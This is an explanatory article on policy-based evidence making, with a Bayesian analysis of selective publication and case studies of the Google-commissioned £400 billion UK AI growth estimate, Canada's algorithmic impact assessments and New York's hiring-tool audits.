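# Policy-based evidence making in claims about the impact and risks of AI

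## What policy-based evidence making is and how to recognise it

Policy-based evidence making is a critical term for selecting or commissioning evidence to justify a policy already decided on. It inverts "evidence-based policy", in which research on the likely effects of policies informs the choice between them and can change it. British critics of government took up the phrase in the 2000s in arguments about subjects such as crime and drugs. It isn't specific to AI, but the same suspicion can easily apply to a sponsored estimate that AI could add £400 billion to the British economy, or to a call for more evidence before anyone regulates AI. In each case one has to ask whether the conclusion came before the study and, if it did, how much the study is worth.

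### How the phrase arose

The model for evidence-based policy came from medicine, where researchers compare patients who receive a treatment with patients who do not, and doctors use the results to decide what to prescribe. Tony Blair's Labour government, elected in 1997, carried the idea into British social policy. Its 1999 white paper *Modernising Government* promised more pilot schemes to test whether policies worked, and evaluations that officials would learn from and act on. In the speech *Scientific Advice, Risk and Evidence Based Policy Making*, Phil Willis (2006), the MP who chaired the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, described the ministers' mantra that they were interested in "what works", not ideology. He then asked, "So does the reality match the rhetoric?"

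A government that promises to follow research has a new reason to want research that supports its policies, and the phrase "policy-based evidence", an inversion of "evidence-based policy", soon appeared in print. Michael Marmot used it in the title of his editorial on alcohol policy in the *British Medical Journal* of 17 April 2004, "Evidence based policy or policy based evidence?". In a July 2006 article on research in higher education, Rebecca Boden and Debbie Epstein blamed the system more than any one minister. They granted that basing policy on rigorous research sounds desirable, but argued that routines of evidence-based policy had become "hardwired" into government, and that government "seeks to capture and control the knowledge producing processes". They thought "policy-based evidence" was a better description of the result.

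Willis's committee gave the phrase its parliamentary definition. It published its report on 8 November 2006, according to the Science and Technology Committee's *First Special Report* (2007), after a year-long inquiry with case studies of drug classification, identity cards and a European directive on electromagnetic fields. In paragraph 89, which Heresy Corner's *Policy v. Evidence* (2009) reproduces, the committee told ministers not to "pick pieces of evidence which support an already agreed policy" or "commission research in order to produce a justification for policy". Picking evidence can mislead even when the quoted studies are sound, because it leaves others out, and research commissioned to justify a policy is unlikely to contradict it.

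The committee had heard an allegation involving both. Tim Hope, a criminologist at Keele University, had worked on burglary reduction for the Home Office, the interior ministry. He told the MPs that the department had written up only one of two case studies, "presumably" because burglary had fallen further in that area, and had handled the data in a way that made the overall findings look much better than they were. He also alleged that officials had advised researchers at the last minute not to present their papers at a criminology conference in July 2003. The MPs called the accusations serious but, as Heresy Corner quotes them, said they were "not in a position to make a judgment" on whether the accusations were true. In its reply, published as an appendix to the Science and Technology Committee's *First Special Report*, the government agreed that credible allegations of malpractice should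 be investigated but did not concede this one. The burglary case therefore illustrates what is meant by policy-based evidence making, but it is weak evidence of how often it happens.

The best-known example of policy-based evidence making is hypothetical. In 2014 Anne Glover, then chief scientific officer to the European Commission, asked an audience to imagine a commissioner who decides over the weekend that the EU should ban credit cards because they lead to personal debt. On Monday the commissioner tells the director general, "Find me the evidence that demonstrates that this is the case". *The politics of evidence* (Parkhurst, 2017) presents the story as an example of biased selection. It could equally illustrate biased commissioning, since the director general might find no existing evidence and have to order a study. The phrase had spread well beyond British ministries by 2015, when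 Oliver Geden wrote in *Nature*, about climate advice, that attempts at policy-based evidence-making dominate everyday politics.

### What the charge does not cover

A government that overrides the evidence and says so is not engaged in policy-based evidence making. Willis said that government "has every right" to adopt policies without an evidence base, and gave the ban on fox hunting as an example of a mainly political or ideological one. The committee objected to pretence, and asked ministers to acknowledge openly when they had no evidence for a policy and when they were knowingly contradicting the evidence, "maybe for very good reason". Its drugs inquiry found that the Home Office was using a drug's legal class to "send messages" to the public as well as to reflect harm. The committee faulted the department for being unclear about this and for having no evidence that the messages had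 any effect.

Some cases are close to this line. When the education secretary, Ruth Kelly, announced a ban on junk food in English schools in 2005, critics complained that nobody had shown it would work. Willis conceded that Kelly never claimed to have evidence: "She merely implied it!" Using the prestige of research in this way deserves criticism, but it isn't policy-based evidence making, because no one produced any evidence.

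Research also isn't suspect merely because the decision came first. Departments routinely evaluate policies they have already adopted, often because the Treasury made evaluation a condition of funding. The research becomes suspect when a bad result could no longer lead anyone to end or change the policy. A 2003 Cabinet Office review, which the government quoted to the Science and Technology Committee, stated that if a policy is "already cast in stone, a pilot is redundant". But William Solesbury of the Centre for Evidence Based Policy and Practice told the committee that ministers were often keen to roll pilots out before the results were ready.

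Motivated reasoning is harder to distinguish from policy-based evidence making. The term means scrutinising arguments less closely when they support what one already wants to believe, and people do it without noticing. Parkhurst distinguishes an "overt politics of evidence", in which groups pursue their interests on purpose, from a "subtle" one that works through unconscious processes and affects technical experts as well as politicians. Policy-based evidence making, as the committee defined it, is the overt kind, so it does not include a minister's sincere misreading of a fair study. But outsiders cannot see intentions. The LSE GV314 Group, a team of staff and students at the London School of Economics, had this problem when it surveyed academics about government pressure. "As a mens rea issue of intention it becomes very difficult to investigate", the group wrote in *Evaluation under contract.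 Government pressure and the production of policy research*, using the lawyers' term for a guilty mind. It pointed out that many officials handle a single project, and that they may want different things from it or be unsure what they want. A usable test therefore has to look at how people designed and released a study, and leave their motives for a separate argument.

Commissioning a study does not by itself make it policy-based evidence making. A commissioned study is paid for by a body with an interest in how its result is used, whoever carries it out, and many such studies displease the people who paid for them. The LSE GV314 Group coded 206 British government evaluations and found that 54% were positive about the policy. The share was 62% for reports by the government's own researchers and 52% for those by university academics. Many unwelcome reports were therefore published. The group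 could code only reports it found online, however, so its figures do not show how many others departments withheld.

### The test

To recognise policy-based evidence making, a reader can ask whether the study could have come out the other way and whether the sponsor would then have published it. If the question, the sample or the method all but guaranteed a favourable answer, that answer provides little new information. If the sponsor publishes only the results that suit it (selective release), even a well-made study is weaker evidence than it appears.

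We can calculate how much less with Bayes' rule. The likelihood ratio of a finding is how probable it is if a claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. The odds on the claim after seeing the finding equal the odds before, multiplied by this ratio. The table's example is a reader who begins at 50%, or odds of one to one, on the claim that some policy works. The probabilities in the table are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

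| What the reader sees | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A favourable result from one independent study | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4.0 | 80% |
| A favourable result from a sponsor that ran four such studies and shows only a favourable one | 0.998 | 0.590 | 1.7 | 63% |
| A favourable result from a study designed so that it nearly always gives one | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |
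| All four of the sponsor's studies, one favourable and three not | 0.026 | 0.410 | 0.06 | 6% |

The independent study is right four times in five, so a favourable result multiplies the odds that the policy works by four. The sponsor does four studies honestly, using the same method, but needs only one favourable result. If the policy does not work, the chance that all four studies are unfavourable is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, so the sponsor has a 59% chance of getting at least one favourable result. If the policy does work, that chance is 99.8% (1 − 0.2⁴). Because the sponsor is likely to have a favourable result either way, seeing one should raise belief that the policy works from 50% to only about 63%. With ten studies to choose from, belief should rise to only about 53%. These figures assume that the studies' errors are independent of one another.

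A referee could check the published study line by line and find nothing wrong with it. But a reader who doesn't know about the other three studies will move to 80% belief and may be badly misled, because if those three were unfavourable, the full set should lower belief to 6%. Norman Glass, director of the National Centre for Social Research, made a related complaint about biased samples when he told the committee that "knowing things that are not so is worse than knowing nothing at all."

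The same thing can happen inside a single study. Parkhurst describes Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in young people. Critics accused the manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, of letting researchers look for new outcomes partway through the trial until they found some that were statistically significant, and then presenting these as the original goals. A 2015 re-analysis found no significant improvement over placebo on any of the trial's main outcomes. The company has not admitted liability. Even if a treatment does nothing, a researcher who tests twenty independent outcomes at the usual 5% threshold has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" result.

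In the table's third row, no results are withheld, but the study's design yields a favourable answer nine times in ten even when the claim is false. A favourable result therefore raises belief in the claim only from 50% to 51%, which hardly justifies running the study. An unfavourable result from the same design would be far more informative, lowering belief to 33%. The best-documented examples of biased designs come from tobacco research, because a 1998 court case in Minnesota forced six companies to open their internal files. According to Parkhurst, researchers who examined Philip Morris's papers on cigarette additives found that the company had changed its study protocols after early results showed harm. They also claimed that it had deliberately made studies too small to detect many effects.

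### Where the tilt gets in

The best evidence on government-commissioned research is a survey by the LSE GV314 Group of 204 academics who had done commissioned evaluations (a 57% response rate). The share who reported a conclusion supportive of the policy was 50% where the department alone had set the precise research questions, 57% where the department and researchers drafted them together, and 23% where the department left them to the researchers.

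Pressure at later stages was common but seems to have achieved little. About half the respondents said that officials had asked for substantial changes to their draft findings, and most of those reached a compromise. Of those who compromised, 52% produced positive reports, compared with 46% of those who received no such request, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The academics' written comments focused on the editing, but the figures suggest that the commissioning had more influence on the findings. One interviewee recalled learning at the outset that the purpose of the report was to show that the programme was cost effective. Another respondent described civil servants replacing the whole case-study sample, so that it was more likely to include people sympathetic to the policy.

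The gap between 50% and 23% is not a measure of bias, because departments may write the tightest specifications for programmes that are already going well. Academics also have a reputation to protect when they describe how they stood up to officials, as the group itself warned. Nobody can turn these percentages into a likelihood ratio either, because nobody knows how many of the policies worked. They do suggest checking who wrote the question first, since that is probably a better clue than who edited the summary.

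### Is it fair to judge a study by who paid for it?

Logicians consider it a fallacy to reject an argument because of its source. A sponsor can fairly object when critics dismiss its study this way, if readers can check the work. When a calculation's data and code are public, readers can judge it by its steps, regardless of who paid for it. Most policy studies are not open in this way. Readers cannot see the second burglary project or the control group that officials vetoed, so the sponsor's identity is evidence about the process that produced the result.

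In the example above, suppose a reader cannot tell whether a favourable study is the only one its sponsor ran or the most favourable of four, and thinks the two equally likely. The reader's belief should then rise from 50% to about 69%, compared with 80% for an independent study and 63% for one known to have been selected from four. If the sponsor had announced the study in advance and promised to publish whatever it found, and the reader trusts the promise, belief can rise to 80%. Belief stays above 50% in all these cases, because sponsorship lowers the weight of a result whose workings nobody can check but does not show that the result is false.

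Drug research gives some reason to apply the discount. Parkhurst cites a study of trials presented at a rheumatology conference in which all the industry-funded trials were positive. Reviews of drug research have repeatedly found that industry sponsorship makes favourable findings more likely. Companies presumably also prefer to pay for trials of drugs they expect to work, so some of the favourable findings may not be due to bias.

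The discount has to apply to every interested party, including campaigners. The committee noticed that people tend to trust industry members of scientific advisory bodies less than representatives of campaign groups. It called this "unfair and illogical" and asked for both to be held to the same standards. In the climate debate, Parkhurst found that a sceptics' forum and a climate research institute each accused the other side of choosing start years to support the trend it claimed.

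### Is any policy evidence innocent?

A more radical critic would say that the charge assumes research can be pure, when somebody always chooses the question for a reason. Parkhurst uses the term "issue bias" for the way evidence can steer a debate towards some concerns and away from others, even when the research is rigorous. Global health has far more evidence on HIV, tuberculosis and malaria than on the neglected tropical diseases of poorer regions, because research funders have made those three a priority. A policy that simply followed the evidence would go on neglecting the other diseases. The LSE GV314 Group reports that Carol Weiss, who studied how governments use research, thought it acceptable even to use research selectively to support a predetermined position, so long as the evidence was available to everyone.

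Weiss disagrees with the committee, which condemns selective use of evidence itself in paragraph 89. Weiss's condition removes the worst of the harm, because an advocate who quotes one study out of four deceives nobody if opponents have access to the other three and time to read them. But the condition does not help with a study whose design determined its result in advance, because publishing the study in full does not change the design.

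People can choose a research question for political reasons without knowing the answer, although the survey figures on who sets the questions suggest that this is hard to separate cleanly from choosing a question for its expected answer. Often the study is an honest answer to a slightly different question from the one that matters. The LSE group cites work on health service evaluations in which the budgets and methods that departments specified led researchers to collect service providers' opinions and general measures of satisfaction, instead of comparing people who had the service with people who did not. A satisfaction survey could find either that users were pleased or that they were not, but its likelihood ratio for whether the programme did them any good may be close to one. If a minister cites the survey as evidence that the programme worked, that second question is the one for which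 to work out the ratio.

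## Sponsored studies of AI's economic benefits

In 2023 Google paid Public First, a British consultancy, to estimate what Google's products, and AI more widely, were worth to the UK. *Google's Impact in the UK 2023* (2023) estimated that generative AI could create "over £400 billion in value for the UK economy by 2030". Ministers and government agencies used that figure for almost two years. In October 2026 a minister told Parliament the figure's source and gave a newer central estimate of £120 billion. Public First and the government have both published at least the outline of their models, so readers can look there for why the estimates differ instead of guessing from who paid.

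### How the figure spread

The UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, asked the investor Matt Clifford to devise a national plan for AI. In the resulting *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which the government published in January 2025, Clifford wrote that AI adoption "could grow the UK economy by an additional £400 billion by 2030". A footnote cited Public First's report, whose title includes Google's name, but did not mention that Google had paid for it. Clifford called current estimates of Britain's AI skills gap "imprecise and outdated" and asked the government to produce a better one, but he did not ask it to check the £400 billion figure.

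The consultancy's £400 billion figure changed from a minimum to a maximum as it was repeated. In 2023 the consultancy had written "over £400 billion". In April 2025 it published more work with Google, and Stanton (2025), in *Unlocking the £200 Billion AI Opportunity*, wrote that Britain stood to gain "up to £400 billion", half of it dependent on getting the workforce to use AI. Skills England, the government's skills agency, also used "up to" in its *Executive summary with introduction and next steps* (2025), updated that November, and named the Public First report as the source.

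Google also cited the number in its policy paper *UK AI opportunity agenda*. Another Google paper, *AI's potential to tackle the UK's productivity puzzle*, cited Clifford's plan to support the company's request that the government's industrial strategy promote AI adoption. Research commissioned by Google had helped to make the case for that plan.

Bot Mutiny's *UK Government's £400 Billion AI Boost Figure Came From a Google-Commissioned Report* (2026), a summary of an investigation by the magazine WIRED, reports that the Conservative peer Lord Holmes asked ministers in January 2025 where the £400 billion figure came from and got no response. The Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked again on 9 October 2026. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied on 26 October that the figure came from "a publicly available 2023 report commissioned by Google" (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).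 Narayan added that the government had since made its own estimates of £55–140 billion in extra gross value added (GVA, the value of what an economy produces less the inputs used up) in 2030, but called them "hugely uncertain". Narayan did not withdraw the £400 billion figure in the answer, as Stan (2026) noted in *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report*.

### How Public First reached £400 billion

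Public First began with O*NET, an American database that breaks about 800 occupations into 17,000 work tasks. It had a large language model classify each task by how likely AI was to cut the time needed by at least half. It then weighted the tasks by their importance, frequency and relevance to each occupation, which gave the share of each job that AI could automate. It used American employment and average wages to combine those shares into broader economic categories, and matched the American occupations to British ones. Finally, it assumed from the history of general-purpose technologies that the full effect would take 10 to 20 years.

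Scoring O*NET tasks is a legitimate approach that other economists also use. But a language model's rating is a judgement about what AI could do, not a measurement of what it does for people at work. One of the experiments that Public First cites found that AI cut the time customer support agents needed to resolve cases by 14%, far less than half.

The method also counts only gains. IET's *AI could boost the British economy by 400bn by 2030 Google says*, a news item from the engineers' professional body, pointed out that the estimate left out the jobs and businesses that might be lost. The published method does not give the assumed share of firms or workers using AI in 2030, so nobody outside the consultancy can reproduce the £400 billion figure.

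### How the government reached £120 billion

The government derived its range from work by economists at the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) multiplied three quantities: how much AI improves performance on a task, the share of tasks it can help with, and the share of firms using it in their core business. They set the first at 30%, the average of the three most precise experimental estimates, and based the second on ratings of O*NET tasks, which Public First's model also uses. They had no comparable figure for current British adoption, so they inferred one from the country's digital infrastructure, skills and mix of industries. They estimated that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth for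 a decade.

In the UK government's *AI Skills Boost* (2026), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology converted these growth rates into pounds and published the calculation. Its medium scenario assumes that the share of firms adopting AI grows by about 25% a year, from 5% in 2024 to 19.2% in 2030 and 47% in 2034. Extra productivity growth of 0.97% a year compounds to 10.1% over the decade. Because adoption in 2030 is only 40.8% of its 2034 level (19.2 ÷ 47), the department counts 40.8% of the 10.1%, which is 4.1%. Applied to a forecast economy of £2,840 billion, this gives about £117 billion.

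The table shows all three scenarios. The bottom row and the 2030 adoption rates for the slow and rapid scenarios are new calculations from the department's formula and inputs, and are not government forecasts.

| | Slow | Medium | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption in 2030 | 14.7% | 19.2% | 22.2% |
| Adoption in 2034 | 30% | 47% | 60% |
| Productivity gain by 2034 | 4.0% | 10.1% | 13.5% |
| Government's estimate for 2030 | £55bn | £117bn | £140bn |
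| If the full ten-year gain arrived by 2030 | £114bn | £287bn | £383bn |

Timing could therefore account for most of the gap between the two headline figures. Bringing the full gain forward to 2030 closes 60% of the gap to £400 billion in the medium scenario and 93% in the rapid one. Timing probably doesn't explain everything, because Public First seems to have expected AI's benefits to be bigger as well as sooner. Its £400 billion is 14.1% of the forecast economy, slightly more than the gain by 2034 even in the rapid scenario. Public First also assumed that the full effect would take at least ten years from 2023, so its £400 billion for 2030 should be only part of a larger gain reached in 2033 or later.

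The consultancy, now called PF Global, attributes the difference to timing. According to Bot Mutiny, its head of economics, Jonathan Dupont, told WIRED that the government's numbers were based on "a much slower rate of adoption than looked possible" in 2023. The firm said it had not changed its view of AI's overall potential, but that its central estimate for 2030 was now much closer to the government's. It also said that its research was independent and that all the assumptions were its own.

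Some of the department's choices behind the lower number are hard to defend. Filippucci and colleagues projected adoption along an S-shaped curve, which speeds up and then levels off, but the department's curve only speeds up, so much of the adoption comes in the last few years before 2034. If adoption rose in a straight line instead, it would reach 30% in 2030, and the same formula would give about £185 billion. Another choice raises the estimate. The formula multiplies the decade's gain by all adoption, including the 5% of firms already using AI in 2024, so it gives a gain of about £28 billion in 2024 itself, before any of the decade's growth has happened. Counting only new adoption would cut the medium estimate to about £97 billion.

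A larger reason for doubt is that the OECD calculations use the abilities of language models as of 2023, with extra software built on top in the medium and rapid scenarios. Models have improved enormously since then. The £120 billion estimate leaves out this improvement and could easily be too low, so it should not be treated as the true value when measuring Google's exaggeration.

### What independent economists find

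Economists with no AI company as a client also disagree widely. Filippucci and colleagues report that forecasts of AI's contribution to labour productivity growth, most of them for the United States, range from 0.1 to about 1 percentage point a year, with much faster growth if AI comes to match people at all cognitive tasks. On the British government's baseline, an extra 0.1 points a year for six years would be worth £17 billion in 2030, and an extra 1 point a year would be worth £175 billion. Because these estimates differ by a factor of ten, a gap between two forecasts is not by itself a sign that somebody skewed one of them.

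The £400 billion figure is still high compared with other estimates. When the government launched its plan, it also had an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could raise productivity by up to 1.5% a year, reported in Channelweb's *UK government unveils multibillion-pound AI investment plan to boost national capacity*. Even that upper limit, sustained for six years, comes to about £265 billion. Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025) reports that the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's budget watchdog, expected AI to raise productivity growth by as much as 0.8 percentage points within ten years, mostly in the second half of the decade. That supports the government's expectation of later gains more than Public First's expectation of earlier ones.

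The evidence so far points weakly in the same direction. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a US Federal Reserve staff paper, found that AI's effects on aggregate productivity growth still appear small. Most American firms were using AI lightly or not at all, and the recent pickup in productivity probably had earlier causes. They think large and persistent effects are likely later. Small effects by mid-2026 fit the British government's model, whose medium scenario has AI adding only about 0.6% to output between 2024 and 2026. They are harder to reconcile with £400 billion by 2030, but they don't rule out a late surge. In Britain, business investment grew by 3.7% a year in the two years to mid-2026, up from 0.5% in the two years before. *AI and growth* (Allas, 2026) concluded that official figures hint at a role for AI but don't confirm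 it.

### Google, the consultancy and the ministers

Google, Public First and the ministers each made different decisions about the £400 billion figure. Whether the study could have reached the opposite conclusion, and whether an unwelcome result would have been made public, therefore depends on whose decisions are examined.

Google asked about "the potential that AI presents for the UK", and a method that adds up time saved can't produce a loss. The study could therefore provide almost no evidence on whether AI would be good for the economy overall. It could still provide evidence on the size of the gain, because the same method would have given a much smaller number if it had assumed slower adoption. Google might well have published an estimate of £100 billion, since that is also a large benefit, and there is no evidence that the company held back a less flattering estimate.

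Google had a use for a large estimate, because the report also contains its requests to government. These are clearly labelled as Google's and include a National Skills Service, more public spending on research, "Innovation Impact Assessments" for new policies, and a national research cloud (Google sells cloud computing). Public First states that Google supplied no additional data, "nor does it endorse any estimates made in the report". This disclaimer is a weak safeguard because the foreword, by Google's managing director for the UK and Ireland, presents the £400 billion as "an untapped potential that can benefit everyone".

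The consultancy's claim to independence may well be true. Bot Mutiny notes that WIRED reported no finding of bias. In 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, rapid adoption was a reasonable guess, and the firm has since lowered its estimate for 2030. But this independence means only that nobody at Google dictated the assumptions. Microsoft commissioned similar modelling for Public First's *Unlocking the UK's AI Potential*, and asked about "the opportunities created by digital technology", while it was investing £2.5 billion in Britain, largely to expand its data centres. A firm with such clients has a reason to choose generous assumptions when several are defensible, and may do so without noticing. Publishing the adoption assumption would have let readers judge this for themselves.

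The ministers come closest to policy-based evidence making. They did not commission the study, so the relevant part of the 2006 parliamentary committee's definition is picking evidence to support a policy already agreed. Their first use of the figure, in January 2025, looks like a failure to check it. Its later use is harder to excuse because, by WIRED's account, ministers had the lower estimate from at least November 2025, and Skills England was still publishing the old one four months after that. The government did publish its own range in January 2026, which counts against deliberate concealment, but the range appeared in an explainer about a training programme, and the explainer does not mention the £400 billion figure. WIRED found no earlier occasion when the government had presented the two numbers together.

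Carelessness could explain all of this, because agencies copy figures from one another and often nobody is responsible for correcting them. The government's central estimate of £120 billion is 70% lower than the £400 billion in its plan, yet Narayan announced no change of policy in the answer. Perhaps £120 billion is reason enough to promote AI adoption. If so, ministers never needed the £400 billion figure to justify the policy and could have dropped it as soon as they had a better one.

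WIRED quoted Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, calling this "hype". Sumedha Deshmukh of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, wanted ministers to check such figures before basing policy on them, fund independent research and find out whether the promised gains arrive. None of the critics WIRED quoted called this policy-based evidence making.

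### Withheld findings and rival sponsors

The study behind the £400 billion figure is at least public. In December 2025 WIRED reported claims that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish economic research with unfavourable findings. If true, this would be selective release, but OpenAI disputes the claims. Outsiders can't easily check them, because the best evidence would be the unpublished research. OpenAI could address much of the suspicion by announcing its studies in advance and committing to publish the results.

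AI companies sometimes publish unwelcome forecasts, although a frightening forecast may also advertise how powerful their products are. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), one of Anthropic's recent economic scenarios has growth of 15.4% a year and 12% unemployment, with a rate of 18% among "cognitive" workers. The essay also complains that nearly all economic studies of AI, whether sponsored or independent, examine how far it could raise productivity, and few examine what people would want the extra output for.

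In Britain's debate about AI and copyright, technology groups and publishing groups have each commissioned their own analysis. Having a study from each side doesn't make the truth likely to lie halfway between them. If each study's design almost guaranteed the answer its sponsor wanted, a reader would learn little from comparing the results. But each sponsor has the money and the motive to find the other's mistakes, so their criticisms of each other's assumptions may be more useful than either headline number.

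Campaigners' research needs the same scrutiny. A campaign report of February 2026 examined claims that AI will benefit the climate and found that 26% cited published academic research, while 36% cited nothing. The campaigners have a cause too, and it's fair to ask whether they would have publicised the results if nearly every claim had been well sourced. Their count is easier to check than an economic forecast, provided that readers can see which claims they included and how they chose them. It measures how well companies and others support their claims, not whether AI will help the climate, since a claim with no citation may still be true and one that cites an academic paper may exaggerate its findings.

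## Algorithmic impact assessments made after the decision

An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured review of an automated system's likely effects on people, meant to inform whether and how the system is used. It covers a single system, such as a program that sorts visa applications, whereas the £400 billion forecast covered a whole economy. The organisation that wants the system usually writes the assessment. If it has already bought or designed the system by then, it has good reason to find the effects acceptable. Canada's federal government requires departments to complete these assessments and publish the results, and its rules are detailed enough to show where a bad result could still affect the decision.

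### The Canadian questionnaire

In Canada, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that make an administrative decision, or help an official make one, such as whether someone may enter the country or receive a benefit. This includes systems where an officer makes the final decision, and pilots that affect real people, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions but not to the tax agency or the armed forces, and it exempts national security systems.

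In the Canadian government, the senior official in charge of a programme is also responsible for its algorithmic impact assessment. The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning the steps the department takes to manage the risk. The risk answers are worth up to 169 points. Questions about data are worth 55 of these, questions about effects on people and the environment are worth 52, and the rest come from questions about the project, the technology and the kind of decision. The mitigation answers are worth up to 77 points, and a department that gets at least 80% of them has its risk score reduced by 15%. The final score, as a percentage of 169, puts the system at one of four levels.

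The table gives the main duties at each level in the 2023 version of the directive, which the government has since amended.

| Level | Score | Expected effects | Peer reviewers | Final decision on each case | Approval to launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none | None | System or human | None required |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, probably reversible | At least one | System or human | None required |
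| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse | At least one | Human | Deputy head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible | At least two | Human | Treasury Board |

A Canadian official defended the scoring to the World Privacy Forum (2024) as a way to match the strictness of the rules to the risk. The Forum warned that errors in such scores, or misreadings of them, can create new risks.

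The mitigation discount can lower a system's level. A system with 95 risk points (56%) would be at Level III, but the discount brings it down to about 81 points (48%) and Level II, where no human has to make the final decision. A system that gets the discount needs about 150 of the 169 risk points to reach Level IV. Rewarding departments for reducing risk is reasonable, but many of the mitigation questions concern processes and paperwork, such as consultations and audit trails, so a department can get many of the mitigation points without showing that harm has become less likely.

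Another rule favours departments that know little about their own systems. Officials who don't know the answer to a question must "select the lowest score option". This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but it also means that a risk the department doesn't know about gets the lowest risk score.

### Where a project could still be stopped

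Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch. No score at either stage obliges them to abandon the system. A higher score leads to more review, more human involvement and approval at a more senior level. Departments can therefore learn from the questionnaire that a system is riskier than they hoped, but someone still has to decide to reject it.

The department can change course most easily at the design stage. It must consult its lawyers from the start, and they may find that it has no legal authority for the project.

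The department also needs a peer review for systems at Level II or above. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), reviewers first check the questionnaire answers, and should go no further until the department has dealt with any discrepancies. But the department chooses the reviewers, may pay them, and can reject their recommendations if it gives reasons. The review should start early enough for the department to fix problems but late enough for reviewers to judge the system it will launch, and by then the department may have spent most of the money.

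At Level III the system needs approval from the deputy head, the most senior civil servant in the department that wants it. The decision goes to an outside body with the power to refuse only at Level IV, where it is made by the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the 2023 amendments made departments publish the assessment and the peer review findings before launch. This gives the public a chance to object, but the 2023 directive does not specify how long before launch, so a department could comply by publishing the day before.

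### How an assessment becomes a justification

A system that its own department places at Level I gets no peer reviewers, although they are the people best placed to challenge the score and their first task is to confirm the impact level. Unknown answers also lower the score, so a department may face less scrutiny if it has investigated its system less. However, the Treasury Board Secretariat oversees compliance and can ask for supporting documents, so a department can't be certain that nobody will check.

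One system at this level helps manage the workload in Employment Insurance, Canada's unemployment benefit. It identifies claims that a recalculation probably wouldn't change, so that officers can concentrate on the others. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for this system give it 30 risk points, which puts it at Level I. Officers will recalculate a claim if the claimant inquires, but Level I didn't require the department to post a notice about the system, so claimants might not know they had anything to ask about. The rating could still be right, since a skipped recalculation may rarely cost anyone much. But it is the department's own judgement, and the rules didn't require an outside review.

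Officials can also repeat the questionnaire. An earlier version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* invited them to use it "as many times as you need" during a project, and an even older version, now archived, gave an estimated completion time of 35 minutes. Repeating it is useful if engineers are redesigning the system to reduce its risks. But an official can reach the same lower level by rewording the answers without changing the system, and departments have to publish only the final result. This is like a sponsor running four studies and showing one, except that the official can see how each answer affects the score.

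### A completed assessment: visa triage

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the published assessment of a system that sorts applications from abroad for temporary resident visas. The system grades applications by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible. It can't refuse anyone, and an officer makes the final decision on every application. The immigration department placed the system at Level II overall and rated its impact on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". Only nine of the assessment's 65 risk questions require a long written answer, and much of the supporting material, including the documents on bias testing, is not public.

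Das and colleagues then compared the assessment with 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration. The three groups of posts that dealt directly with these visas made up about 5% of the total. One person wanted her parents to visit before she gave birth, and another had a time-limited job offer. Several tried to work out how much money an applicant must show, or how long a decision would take, from other people's experience.

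These posts are not evidence that the triage system harmed anyone. Officers made the refusals, and the system may well have shortened the average wait. But the posts do suggest that a good assessment would check whether applicants the system doesn't find eligible wait longer because others move ahead of them. Das and colleagues found little detail in the assessment on how the sorting affects the processing of applications. If an assessor counts wrongful refusals as harm but doesn't count delays, they can truthfully report that a system that never refuses anyone has little impact.

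The outside review was mostly about how well the model was built. The National Research Council, a federal research agency, called the approach "excellent, simple and clear" and recommended trying more complex models. The department kept its simpler model, a decision tree, because it is easier to explain. In this case the department's freedom to reject advice probably helped transparency. But reviewers focused on technique were unlikely to conclude that the department shouldn't sort applicants this way at all.

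The case also provides the best defence of late assessments, which is that they can help people contest how a department uses a system even when they come too late to affect the decision to build it. The Level II rating obliged the department to publish the review's findings, so outsiders now know what kind of model it uses and that it retrains the model every three months. The department has also stated publicly that the system refuses nobody, and an applicant's lawyer or a journalist could quote the assessment against it if that turned out to be false. Das and colleagues could dispute the "little to no impact" rating only because officials had to write it down and publish it.

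### Audits of hiring tools in New York

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated tool in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for race and gender bias within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The law does not forbid using a tool that does badly in the audit, although ordinary discrimination law still applies. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also let auditors decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

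For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because some may not have used a tool the law covers, and outsiders can't tell which ones did. An employer could therefore hide an embarrassing audit by not publishing it, so the published audits may well be better than the typical one.

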